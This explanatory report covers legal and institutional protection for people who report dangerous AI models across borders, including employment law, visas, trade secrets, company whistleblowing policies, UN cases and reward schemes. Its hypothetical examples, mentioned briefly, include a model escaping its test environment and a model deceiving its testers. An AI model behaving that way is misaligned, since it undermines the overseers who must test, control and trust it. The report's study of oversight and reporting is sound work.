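In March 2025 a federal judge in Washington State let a retaliation claim proceed even though the employee, a US citizen named Smith, had worked in South Korea. Smith worked for a subsidiary of Coupang, an American company, and said he lost his job after raising concerns about transactions with Iranian entities. The judge considered his citizenship, the law named in his contract, and where he and his supervisors were located, and found that the employment relationship was centered in the United States. Proskauer's *Washington Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim* (2025) calls this a troubling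 decision that may prove an outlier. Proskauer represents employers, but it is right that most courts have been stricter. Two months later, according to Proskauer's *DC District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Retaliation Claim*, a judge in the District of Columbia dismissed the claim of a man who had administered security systems at a US military base in Germany.

If the London engineer's contract says that California law applies, the engineer's case would differ from those of Garvey and Daramola, whose contracts named foreign law, and the engineer might be able to make an argument like Smith's. But the Labor Department's review board treats the main place of work as the key factor. The engineer would also have to show that the report concerned fraud on investors and not just a dangerous model.

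California's AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't specify whether it covers staff abroad. California courts presume that state statutes apply only within the state, so a safety engineer in London would probably struggle to use it.

These limits make sense because Hong Kong and Canada have their own labor laws and courts, and an American judge who applied US law there could come into conflict with them. But the limits mean that staff of multinational companies abroad mostly have to rely on local law if their employers punish them for giving information to the United States, even though it is willing to pay them for that information. AIWI notes that 20% of the SEC's whistleblower rewards in 2021 went to people outside the country.

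Congress has extended protection abroad in another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, which makes it a crime to retaliate against someone who gives law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offense. The D.C. Circuit judges pointed out that this provision expressly applies outside the United States. However, only prosecutors can enforce it, and a model that gives dangerous answers may not involve any federal offense.

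### What a contract can't sign away

The engineer in London loses little protection through the clause choosing California law. Under an EU regulation known as Rome I, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, an employer and a worker can choose the law for their contract, but their choice can't take away protections they couldn't have waived under the law that would otherwise have applied. That law is normally the law of the country where, or from which, the worker habitually works. If there is no such country, it is the law of the country where the place of business that hired the worker is located. In either case, a court can apply another country's law if the contract is clearly more closely connected with that country.

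If an engineer works in London under a contract that chooses California law, a judge has to compare California law with British law. California generally lets an employer dismiss someone without giving a reason, while Britain doesn't allow dismissal for a protected disclosure. The engineer keeps the British protection whatever the contract says, because London is the habitual place of work. A temporary posting, such as three months in San Francisco, wouldn't change that.

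The worker's nationality matters little. A Belgian who works in Germany for a French company would normally have German protection. However, an engineer who alternates months between London and Dublin might have to argue about which city is the real base before anyone considers the report.

Other rules determine which court can hear the case. In both Britain and the EU, workers can generally sue where they habitually work, even if the employer is based elsewhere. A clause that sends all disputes to California doesn't bind them if they signed it before the dispute arose. The engineer can therefore go to a British employment tribunal.

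British whistleblower law suits cross-border reports fairly well. It covers dangers that arise abroad as well as in Britain. If an engineer works for the London subsidiary of a Californian company, they can report to the parent company when it is mainly responsible for the problem, and the law treats this much like a report to the employer. A confidentiality clause can't prevent a protected disclosure.

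A report to a foreign regulator is riskier. Neither the EU's AI Office nor California's attorney general is on the British government's list of prescribed regulators, so the engineer would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosure. Telling the employer first is one way to meet part of those conditions. The engineer could write to the company and contact the AI Office if nothing happens, but the company could then easily guess who made the report.

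### Reporting to Brussels from outside the EU

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to an AI provider, wherever they live. The labeler in Nairobi can probably use it, because the office wants to hear from suppliers' staff. But the labeler probably can't rely on the EU's Whistleblower Directive if the outsourcing firm then dismisses them.

The directive covers suppliers' staff, as the National Whistleblower Center points out, but it has no clause that extends protection to workers outside the EU. It works through the laws of the member states, which a Kenyan court has no duty to apply. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because its passage on whistleblowers, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 172*, doesn't mention people abroad.

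AIWI reads the EU protection as covering people whose contracts are subject to EU law. This is plausible, but no court has to follow it. An employee in California who used the tool to report to the AI Office could even be worse off than if they had reported at home, because SB 53 doesn't cover reports to the AI Office.

If the outsourcing firm is registered in Luxembourg, the labeler could sue it there, since EU rules let workers sue an employer where it is based. But the judge would use Rome I to decide which country's law applied. Because the labeler habitually works in Nairobi, that would probably be Kenyan law, unless the contract named the law of an EU country.

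Kenya's Employment Act requires employers to have a fair reason for dismissing someone. It specifically bars them from dismissing people for complaining about their employer, but the labeler complained about a client's model. The main award for unfair dismissal is capped at 12 months' pay. A labeler who earned $300 a month would get at most $3,600, and perhaps nothing if the firm let a fixed-term contract expire. A general whistleblower law, which Kenyan lawmakers have proposed several times, could offer more.

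The labeler might do better by also suing the Californian company, as Facebook moderators in Nairobi have sued Meta. California courts generally enforce foreign money judgments if the foreign court had jurisdiction and gave both sides a fair hearing, but they wouldn't have to enforce an order to reinstate the labeler.

According to Pingen, confidentiality was the main safeguard until August 2026 for anyone who told the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act. It still is for people outside the EU. The labeler should therefore report anonymously and leave out details that only a few raters on one shift would know.

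Even within the EU, it isn't clear that the directive has made cross-border cases easier. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, asked 40 organizations and authorities in five member states whether such cases were now handled more effectively. Thirty-four didn't know, four saw some or moderate improvement, and two saw none. Fifteen respondents knew of the reporting tools run by EU institutions, but none had used them. The survey is small and measures opinions rather than outcomes, but if the people who work on whistleblowing can't tell whether the system works across borders, an employee has little basis for judging whether it would protect them.

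### The user in Berlin

Although the user lives in the EU, the directive doesn't protect them because they learned of the hazard at home rather than through work. Some members of NEIWA, a network of European whistleblowing authorities, want to extend protection to anyone who learns of a violation, whether at work or elsewhere (NEIWA, 2026).

The German customer may also be unable to report this hazard to the AI Office. The office's complaints tool isn't anonymous, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, according to the European Commission. Those articles require companies to manage the risks of general-purpose models, so they are the most likely to cover a model that explains how to sabotage a water supply. The office's whistleblower tool does accept reports about general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, so a Kenyan with a professional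 connection can use it to report the hazard anonymously.

The user could try to show that the chatbot broke one of the act's rules for AI systems, such as the ban on certain manipulative practices. If the user ran a business that built its own product on the model, the business could complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through a third channel, again under its own name. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* describes this process. For everyone else, the quickest step is to use the company's own reporting form, since only the company can change the model.

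EU consumer rules give the user some protection if the company sues over its terms of service, but they don't stop it from closing the account. A company that sells to consumers in Germany can generally sue them only in German courts, and it can't remove their mandatory consumer rights by choosing California law in its terms. A California court might still accept the case, but the company would have trouble enforcing the judgment in Germany.

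| | Best recipient | Available shield | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer in London** | The company, in writing and with a lawyer's advice, then a prescribed regulator, or the AI Office if the company does nothing | British whistleblower law, in a British tribunal | Loss of a work visa, a trade secret suit in California, and a dispute over whether harm was "likely" |
| **Labeler in Nairobi** | The AI Office's whistleblower tool, anonymously | Confidentiality, plus Kenyan law on unfair dismissal | An expired contract, blacklisting, and low compensation |
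| **User in Berlin** | The company's reporting form, or the AI Office's complaints tool if the chatbot breaks a rule for AI systems | Consumer rights in German courts, but no whistleblower protection | Loss of the account, legal costs, and liability for publishing dangerous instructions |

### Visas

Suppose the London engineer is Indian and has a British Skilled Worker visa, which depends on the employer's sponsorship. If the company dismisses the engineer, it must tell the Home Office within ten working days. The Home Office then normally shortens the visa so that it ends after 60 days. The engineer may therefore have to leave the UK even if the company never threatens deportation.

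A British tribunal can order an employer to continue a dismissed whistleblower's pay and benefits until the hearing if it finds the worker will probably win. The statute doesn't mention visa sponsorship, so the order could protect the salary of an engineer on a sponsored visa without settling whether the engineer may stay in Britain.

An H-1B worker in California has the same 60 days, but must normally wait 180 days before taking a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to federal court. The worker can continue the case from abroad because the retaliation took place in the United States, but meeting lawyers and finding witnesses will be harder. A worker who transferred from a foreign office on an L-1 visa has even fewer options, since that visa only covers jobs within the same corporate group.

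### Secrets and exports

Daramola's use of American servers didn't give him American protection. If he had copied confidential files from them, Oracle might still have argued that American trade secret law applied to him. That law covers conduct abroad if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the theft. A federal appeals court applied this rule in 2024 in *Motorola v. Hytera*, a civil case about radio technology. The law's whistleblower immunity covers confidential reports to American officials but not to foreign ones. An engineer who sends a test log from a Californian server to officials in Brussels could therefore be sued under the law without being protected by its immunity.

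British and EU law have defenses for people who reveal secrets in the public interest, but a California judge might not apply them. English courts have sometimes ordered an American employer to stop suing its London staff in the United States, as in *Samengo-Turner v. Marsh & McLennan* (2007), but getting such an order is expensive. The engineer is much safer describing what the model did and letting the regulator demand the log from the company.

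Export controls create a similar problem. Sending technical information about a controlled item abroad, even by email, can count as an export. American controls also apply when the information moves between two foreign countries, so the engineer might need a license or a valid exception to send it from London to Brussels. A plain description of a model's behavior will rarely contain controlled technology, but a transcript with detailed steps for making a nerve agent might. A serious, deliberate violation can carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

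Yet regulators also need whistleblowers to enforce export controls. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower program could help the US Commerce Department find people who smuggle AI chips into China. Someone who reports a smuggler usually needs to hand over invoices and shipping records rather than chip designs, so the report itself is less likely to be an illegal export.

State secrecy is harder to get around. If the engineer's team also tests models for the British military, the Official Secrets Act, which has no public-interest defense, may cover the results. A worker who commits a crime by making a disclosure loses the protection of British whistleblower law. The EU directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law, and NEIWA reports that some member states exclude soldiers or intelligence staff from whistleblower protection altogether. Before writing a report,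 people in such jobs need to find out which officials have clearance to receive it.

A reporter can also commit a crime in obtaining the evidence. The EU directive protects people from liability for acquiring information unless they committed a separate offense to get it, such as breaking into a computer. NEIWA says it is unclear whether someone who secretly recorded a meeting to prove a violation could face prosecution. An engineer in London who records a video call with Paris and San Francisco may have to consider three sets of recording laws.

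The user in Berlin has no duty of secrecy to the company. But posting the model's full answer could help someone attack a water supply, and in some cases German law punishes publishing instructions for serious crimes. The user can make the point publicly without including the instructions.

### When a state does the threatening

A company can dismiss an engineer, sue them or withdraw their visa sponsorship, but it can't lawfully detain their parents. Threats to relatives are mainly a method of transnational repression by states. There seem to be no publicly known cases of a state threatening the relatives of someone who reported a dangerous AI model.

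The risk is still worth considering for a researcher whose family lives in a country with a state-backed AI industry, especially if the report concerns military work. Employment law would offer almost no protection against it. The researcher would need help from the police or immigration authorities, and perhaps advice from a human rights group before reporting. In September 2026 the UN Human Rights Council held its first dedicated dialogue on transnational repression and arbitrary detention, according to ISHR. A week later, UN experts warned in a joint statement that this repression keeps people from dealing safely with national and international bodies. Their proposals concern states, so they wouldn't help the engineer with an ordinary dismissal.

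It may be unclear whether a company or a state is responsible for retaliation. Suppose a state-owned company dismisses a researcher and the police then question the researcher's brother. The two acts may have a common cause, or the police may have acted on their own. A lawyer should treat them as separate until there is evidence of a connection, because they call for different remedies.

### Could countries recognize each other's protection?

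Countries could mutually recognize protected status. An authority in one country would certify that a report met that country's legal conditions for protection, and courts elsewhere would accept the certification. If Britain certified the engineer's report, a Californian judge would have to treat it as protected in a trade secret case. No such system seems to exist for whistleblowers. The existing recognition of foreign judgments helps people collect money after they win but doesn't protect them while they report.

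Countries would be reluctant to recognize a status that their own law wouldn't grant. Britain protects reports of likely dangers that break no law, while California's general statute doesn't. Even the EU's members differ, because only some have extended the directive to all breaches of national law. NEIWA says these differences complicate cross-border cases, and it recommends a broader common minimum that covers serious wrongdoing under both EU and national law. That seems a sensible first step, since recognition is easier when the conditions for protection are similar. But even if adopted, it wouldn't bind Kenya or the United States.

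Beri and Baker propose giving American S visas to AI whistleblowers from other countries. The visa already exists, but it is for people with critical information about organized crime or terrorism, and a law enforcement agency has to request it. Congress limited it to 250 main recipients a year. A witness to a chip-smuggling ring might qualify, but a data labeler in Nairobi who reports a chatbot's dangerous answer probably wouldn't, because the answer isn't organized crime.

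Canada offers a better model for someone who already has a work visa. Since 2019, foreign workers whose permits tie them to an abusive employer have been able to apply for an open permit, which lets them work for almost anyone. In 2022 Canada added reprisals to its definition of abuse. Officials need only reasonable grounds to believe that the worker is suffering abuse or at risk of it, so the worker doesn't have to win a court case first. A similar permit in Britain or the United States would address the 60-day problem. Some people might file weak reports to prolong their stay, but a government could limit this by issuing a short permit and renewing it only while a regulator or court was still considering the case.

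Regulators can also make agreements to cooperate. Securities regulators have shared evidence under a multilateral agreement since 2002, and more than 120 have signed it. National AI safety institutes formed an international network in 2024, but they cooperate on science and testing, not on protecting people who report dangers. An agreement between the AI Office and California's attorney general could let the office pass on the labeler's warning without naming the labeler. The attorney general, who is much closer to the company, could then question it. The agreement should require the labeler's consent before anyone shares identifying details.

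Some treaties already protect people who report wrongdoing, but mostly on subjects other than AI. The UN Convention against Corruption requires its nearly 200 parties to consider protecting people who report corruption, and to consider agreements for relocating witnesses abroad. A state can comply by considering these measures and rejecting them. A treaty on AI would need stronger wording to give much help to people who report dangerous behavior.

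*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what a treaty limiting how states develop large AI models might include if whistleblowers were one way to discover cheating. A cheating government might watch its researchers on video or tamper with their computers, so an encrypted website wouldn't be safe enough. Instead, the researchers would regularly visit a building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation didn't give a whistleblower away. The parties would agree in advance on what people could disclose. Whistleblowers could describe a violation in general terms, but normally couldn't take out model files, data or code. They might also get asylum or refugee status.

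This plan is much more practical than a bare promise not to retaliate, because it addresses how someone under surveillance could report at all. The agreed limits would also help with trade secrets and export controls, since reporters would know what they could lawfully say. But the plan is still a proposal, and it depends on the consent of the states that would have something to hide. Asylum would protect a researcher who escaped, but not relatives who stayed, unless the treaty covered them too. Baker and colleagues also accept that a state might keep a secret by dividing up the work and choosing loyal staff, so they list whistleblowing alongside five other methods of checking compliance, including security features in AI chips and sensors in data centers.

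## What must companies and public bodies do beyond obeying the law?

Most whistleblower laws would help the London engineer only after a dismissal. An institutional guarantee can protect the engineer earlier, but it does little unless specific people must take specific actions by set dates.

### From first contact to published results

If the engineer tells a compliance team or a regulator that a model can escape its test environment, the recipient should find out what the engineer could lose, and when, before contacting anyone else. A visa that expires in March calls for different help from a share sale in May. The World Bank Group's complaint office already plans protection this way, though it has no reliable record of whether complainants ended up safer. Compliance staff should ask the engineer for visa details, because requesting one employee's visa file from human resources could expose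 the engineer by letting human resources guess the reason.

The recipient then needs the engineer's consent before revealing their name or approaching the company. The evidence for requiring consent is somewhat better, since a few people in Spannagel's survey thought the UN's attention had harmed them. But one frightened person can't be allowed to stop a dangerous model from being fixed. If the model is attacking a hospital, for example, the recipient has to act at once and should warn the engineer first if possible.

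One named person should be responsible for the engineer's safety. Since 2016 British regulators have required large banks to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director. In June 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about someone the bank had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job. A champion therefore needs enough authority to stop a chief executive. The work also has to continue when the champion leaves. Sinclair complains that leaders of the UN Human Rights Council have discussed reprisals in some years and not in others, although people kept bringing them cases.

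Acknowledging a report promptly takes little effort, and someone who hears nothing may go to the press, assuming that nobody will act. No experiment seems to have tested how much a prompt acknowledgment helps. An automated reply alone, like the one Barton-Cooper got from xAI, is not enough.

After an engineer makes a report, somebody has to watch for retaliation. The recipient of the report could record the engineer's pay, performance rating, duties and right to sell shares that day, then check for changes after three, six, 12 and 24 months and at every share sale. The two-year limit is a judgment that Spannagel's survey supports only weakly, and a manager could wait until it has passed to retaliate. Checking one person's pay also draws attention to them, so reviewing the whole team would be safer.

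If the company ignores the hazard or punishes the engineer, the case should go to someone who doesn't report to the executives involved. The company should set a fixed deadline for this rather than leave it to the compliance team's discretion. If the model is already on the internet, the deadline should be measured in hours. At OpenAI, such a rule might have put the June 27 alert before the board's safety committee the same day. The committee could still have made the same mistake, especially if it heard only from the people who had let the test continue.

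Finally, the organization should publish what happened, at least in numbers. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) suggests tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, cases of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. A retaliation rate based on few reports is uncertain. If a company received 15 reports and found no retaliation, the true rate could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. Managers who want good figures may also discourage people from reporting.

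### What the companies promise

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published theirs by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). When surveyed for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions.

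| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Misconduct, and safety concerns even if no rule has been broken | Suspected breaches of Anthropic's own safety policy; unpublished policies cover the rest | Google's general code of conduct | Unpublished |
| **Who investigates** | Compliance team, with subject experts on safety | The executive in charge of the safety policy, or the president if the report is about that executive | No AI-specific process published | Unpublished |
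| **Access to the board** | Compliance may pass a concern to a board committee | No direct route for staff clearly described | Unpublished for AI concerns | Unpublished |
| **Contractors** | Covered, but should take some concerns to their own employer first | Research partners seem to be covered; others unclear | Google's code applies to them | Unpublished |
| **Former staff** | Mentioned only for the EU | Unclear | Unclear | Unpublished |
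| **Regular figures on outcomes** | None | None, though Anthropic promises to monitor the system | None | None |

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed, and it would cover the engineer's report even though the escape broke no law. But OpenAI (2026) handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the person when its review ends. The review checks whether the right people decided with enough information, and OpenAI states that it isn't a formal investigation.

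An engineer who thinks well-informed executives made a reckless decision could therefore learn only that the right executives made it. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this approach, since compliance staff can't judge whether a model is safe, and a company can't reopen every launch because someone disagrees. An independent technical reviewer could address both problems, but OpenAI doesn't promise one.

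OpenAI's monitoring is also weaker than it looks. Its staff "may" contact a reporter 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, and the examples given are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. A safety review isn't an investigation, so the engineer might never be contacted. Even if they were, it could be months before the next pay review or share sale.

AIWI concluded that OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of its 13 recommendations. But it found that the policy had no way to appeal, no clear separation from the legal department and no promise outside the EU appendix to get consent before revealing identifying information. The policy also didn't mention some duties under California's SB 53, such as sending monthly updates to the person who made the report. OpenAI must meet these duties anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy won't learn about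 them.

Anthropic's arrangement is weak in a different way because reports about its safety policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out that policy. When AIWI reviewed the arrangement, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder. He was well placed to fix a fault quickly, but a report that the company had broken its safety policy could also imply that he had done his job badly. Reports about his own conduct are an exception, but that may not help a reporter who doesn't know what he approved. However, Anthropic promises internal and external reviews of compliance, and AIWI calls it the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its system.

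Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists ways for outsiders to report problems, including an email address for users who find a jailbreak. These channels are useful, but offering them doesn't commit Anthropic to leaving a person's account open after they report a problem.

AIWI writes that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, though it bases this on interviews rather than a representative survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives annual reminders to workers about the policy as an example of a healthy culture. Reminders help employees who don't know the policy, but not those who know it and distrust the company.

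They may be right to be careful. AIWI reports that 75% of people with successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first reported internally, as had 95% of people in the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same 100 people, and 20 of them suffered retaliation, it would have happened to 19 of the 75 who reported internally first (25%) and one of the other 25 (4%). But the figures describe different groups, so this comparison is only suggestive. People who go straight to the SEC confidentially may also escape retaliation because their employer never finds out.

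### When OpenAI fired three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

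The cases differ. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email that an OpenAI error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. A letter from the three researchers, quoted by ABC News, said he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Koch reports that Balesni said he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations. Koch, who leads AIWI and wrote the article with two others, notes that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

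OpenAI could have fired all three without violating the wording of its own policy. The policy protects people who raise concerns internally or go to an "outside authority", meaning a public body. METR is a private nonprofit, so sharing information with it without permission could count as misconduct. Korbak's case depends largely on what OpenAI had allowed him to tell METR. His written instructions and records of how OpenAI treated colleagues who shared similar material would be good evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

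The firings reveal a gap in OpenAI's guarantee, though they don't prove that it retaliated. A company can invite an evaluator in and still punish an employee who answers the evaluator's questions. The company could close this gap by agreeing in writing on what staff may share and letting the evaluator see any planned discipline over those contacts. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

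In November, Google DeepMind employees petitioned the company to remove a contract clause that bans them from criticizing it even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarizes a Washington Post report, reports that Google didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. Google was dropping it from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) also reported the easier terms for new hires. An unenforced clause can still frighten people, as OpenAI's did, and the staff with old contracts know the most about past decisions. If Google won't enforce the clause, it loses nothing by releasing them from it in writing.

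Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, and the Future of Life Institute knew of no public case of retaliation there between summer and November 2025. This is mildly encouraging, but a few months without a public case is weak evidence of how the company would treat someone who embarrassed it.

### Can the UN protect its own staff?

In December 2005, after the scandal over its oil-for-food program in Iraq, the UN banned retaliation against staff who report misconduct. It opened an Ethics Office the next month, and staff who suffer retaliation can ask that office for protection. If the office finds an apparent link between the report and the harm, it refers the case to the UN's internal investigators. The administration must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This test is close to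 the American one that Trevor Murray relied on, and the policy as written is better than anything the AI companies have published.

The UN's system for protecting whistleblowers worked badly for James Wasserstrom, an American who reported suspected corruption in the UN mission in Kosovo in 2007. The mission's police searched his home and car and put up his photograph at its offices. The UN Ethics Office, which was supposed to protect him, found no retaliation. A UN tribunal decided in his favor in 2012 and later awarded him $65,000, but the UN's appeals tribunal threw out the judgment in 2014. It reasoned that judges can't review the Ethics Office's findings because they are only recommendations.

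In 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior official at the UN's human rights office, gave French authorities an internal report on French soldiers who had sexually abused children in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him for disclosing confidential information. A tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension, an outside panel called its handling of the abuse a "gross institutional failure", and internal investigators cleared Kompass in January 2016. He resigned a few months later.

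Emma Reilly worked at the same office and objected to its practice of confirming to China whether particular activists would attend Human Rights Council sessions. The UN is meant to protect such people from reprisals. It said that it had stopped the practice in 2015 and that nobody had come to harm. It dismissed her in 2021 for unauthorized contacts with outsiders, but she maintains that this was retaliation. As in the OpenAI firings, the employer could object to how she had spread the information without objecting to her original complaint.

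These are famous cases, so they can't show how often the system fails. A 2018 review by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit provides better evidence. It compared the whistleblower policies of UN organizations with a list of good practices and found that no policy met all of them. The Unit wanted an independent outside body to hear appeals when an ethics office found no apparent retaliation. The UN had already strengthened its main policy in 2017. When someone who reports misconduct may be at risk, investigators can now alert the Ethics Office with that person's consent, so protection can begin before any harm.

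The UN's reforms were partly a response to outside pressure, including a US law that lets the government withhold part of its contributions from UN agencies with poor whistleblower protection. AI companies have no equivalent funder, although a large customer or investor could make similar demands. The UN's experience suggests that an employer can write good rules for itself but needs an outsider to decide cases that would embarrass its leaders.

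### Who can investigate, and who can only listen

A public body can be independent of the company and still have no power to help the reporter.

| | Can it investigate the model? | Can it penalize the developer? | Can it act on retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, that is for national authorities and courts |
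| **California attorney general** | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, up to $1 million per violation through the courts | Employees usually have to sue |
| **California Labor Commissioner** | No | Not for a dangerous model | Investigates retaliation under the state's Labor Code |
| **California's Office of Emergency Services** | Collects incident reports | No | No |
| **SEC** | Only if the company may have misled investors | Yes, for securities violations | Can take the employer to court |
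| **Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)** | Only as a workplace hazard | Only for workplace safety violations | Yes, under listed laws, none of them about AI |
| **AI security institutes** | Test models, mostly by agreement with companies | No | No |

The AI Office has the strongest powers over the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine their developers. But if a company in Paris fires someone for writing to the Office, the person must go to a French authority or court.

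The SEC can bring cases against employers for retaliation. It first did so in 2014 against the hedge fund adviser Paradigm Capital, which paid $2.2 million to settle that charge and others. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Employees who tell only their company can lose that protection, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may still protect them.

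AI security institutes are often best able to understand reports of dangerous AI behavior. Staff at the British institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would understand a report about a model deceiving its testers much better than a workplace safety inspector would. They could also rerun the test if the company cooperated. But they can't order a company to stop or give a fired engineer their job back, and a report to them may not count as a protected disclosure. They should tell people this before accepting any details and offer to pass the report, with consent, to a body that can act. Otherwise the engineer may have to repeat the report to several bodies, risking exposure each time.

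### An office for AI whistleblowers

A single office for the whole industry could end this confusion. Beri and Baker propose one that would receive and investigate reports, and protect and pay the people who make them. It could also advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. By keeping its files for years, it could connect a report with earlier ones about the same company. In at least two thirds of their 30 cases, someone had already blown the whistle on the organization, though most of these organizations were very large and would have attracted several complaints anyway.

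The Netherlands opened a House for Whistleblowers in 2016 to advise people and investigate both wrongdoing and retaliation. By late 2017 the House hadn't completed a single investigation, and its leaders had resigned. It later improved, but a similar office for AI would have an even harder start because it would have to hire engineers who could earn far more at AI companies.

Beri and Baker would model the rewards on those of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when a tip leads to more than $1 million in penalties. They credit that program with recovering more than $4 billion from 2010 to 2023, but the total doesn't show how many people would have come forward without a reward.

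The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees had exposed 41% of those in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. In health care, people who reveal fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. The gap suggests that rewards matter a great deal, though they may not explain all of it, because health care differs in other ways, such as having detailed bills that employees can use as proof.

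Critics of rewards object to the financial motive. In 2014 Britain's financial regulators advised against rewards, partly because they feared that people would wait for a fraud to grow or lure others into one. The SEC can reduce an award if the person delayed unreasonably or took part in the violation, and can raise it if they used the company's own channels. Money seems to be only one reason among several for reporting. Beri and Baker found signs of a financial motive in 27% of their cases and a moral one in at least 87%. They also cite a study of people who sued drug companies and stood to receive 15% to 25% of the proceeds. Those people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, but few people would tell a researcher that they did it for the money.

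False and useless reports take up staff time. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the nearly 25,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2024. An AI office could expect worse, because a chatbot can write thousands of plausible complaints in a day. The SEC requires people who want an award to declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true, and it can bar those who keep filing frivolous claims. These rules stop liars from being paid, but someone still has to read the reports. The awards cost taxpayers little because they come from a fund financed by penalties.

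The larger problem is that SEC-style rewards don't fit AI hazards very well. California can collect at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, so a single violation could never exceed the SEC's threshold. Without the threshold, the reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the $4 million in shares that the engineer in an earlier example stood to lose. In the EU, a fine of 3% of a company's $50 billion revenue would be $1.5 billion, and a reward of 10% to 30% would be $150 million to $450 million. The EU offers no such reward, and sums that large could give people a strong reason to let a small hazard grow.

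Someone who warned of a lawful danger would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. A fixed payment for a confirmed hazard, like the bounties companies pay for software flaws, would suit AI better. The office could pay more for early warnings, so that nobody gained by waiting. Companies could fund the payments through a levy, but they should have no say in who gets paid.

### Money, lawyers and somewhere to go

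Rewards arrive years after the report, but a dismissed worker needs money for rent and a lawyer within weeks. AIWI helps AI insiders find free lawyers and offers defense grants. Such help is most valuable before someone reports, because a few hours of advice can keep them from going to the wrong authority or copying the wrong file. A grant can't cover a lawsuit as long as Murray's unless the fund is very large or supports only a few people.

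Human rights groups have more experience with emergency aid. Dublin-based Front Line Defenders gives people at risk grants of up to €7,500 for expenses such as security equipment, legal fees, medical care or a temporary move. The maximum grant would replace more than two years of pay for a labeler in Nairobi who earns $300 a month, while a senior engineer in San Francisco might spend it on two days of a lawyer's time.

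Some programs also help people leave. Shelter City, which began in the Netherlands, usually hosts human rights defenders for three months so that they can rest, get training and make contacts. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have interviewed participants and the people who run such programs. Many participants value the rest and the new contacts, but they also worry about relatives at home and the danger of going back. These studies rarely compare participants with similar people who stayed, and those who return to the most dangerous places may be the hardest to interview later. There is therefore fairly good evidence that relocation gives people a break, but much weaker evidence that it makes them safer in the long run.

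Few AI workers need to go into hiding. For an engineer on a sponsored visa, the most useful relocation aid would probably be an immigration lawyer and a new employer willing to take over the sponsorship within 60 days. A worker threatened by their government would need the same help as a human rights defender, including help for their family.

The managers of a whistleblower fund have to choose whom to help, often before anyone has checked the report. Waiting for proof would leave people without money when they need it most. The fund could pay for a first legal consultation for anyone with a plausible concern, and ask for more evidence before paying for a lawsuit. It should also publish its donors' names and keep donors out of individual decisions. Otherwise a company could dismiss a whistleblower as the paid agent of a rival, an accusation that might sometimes be true.
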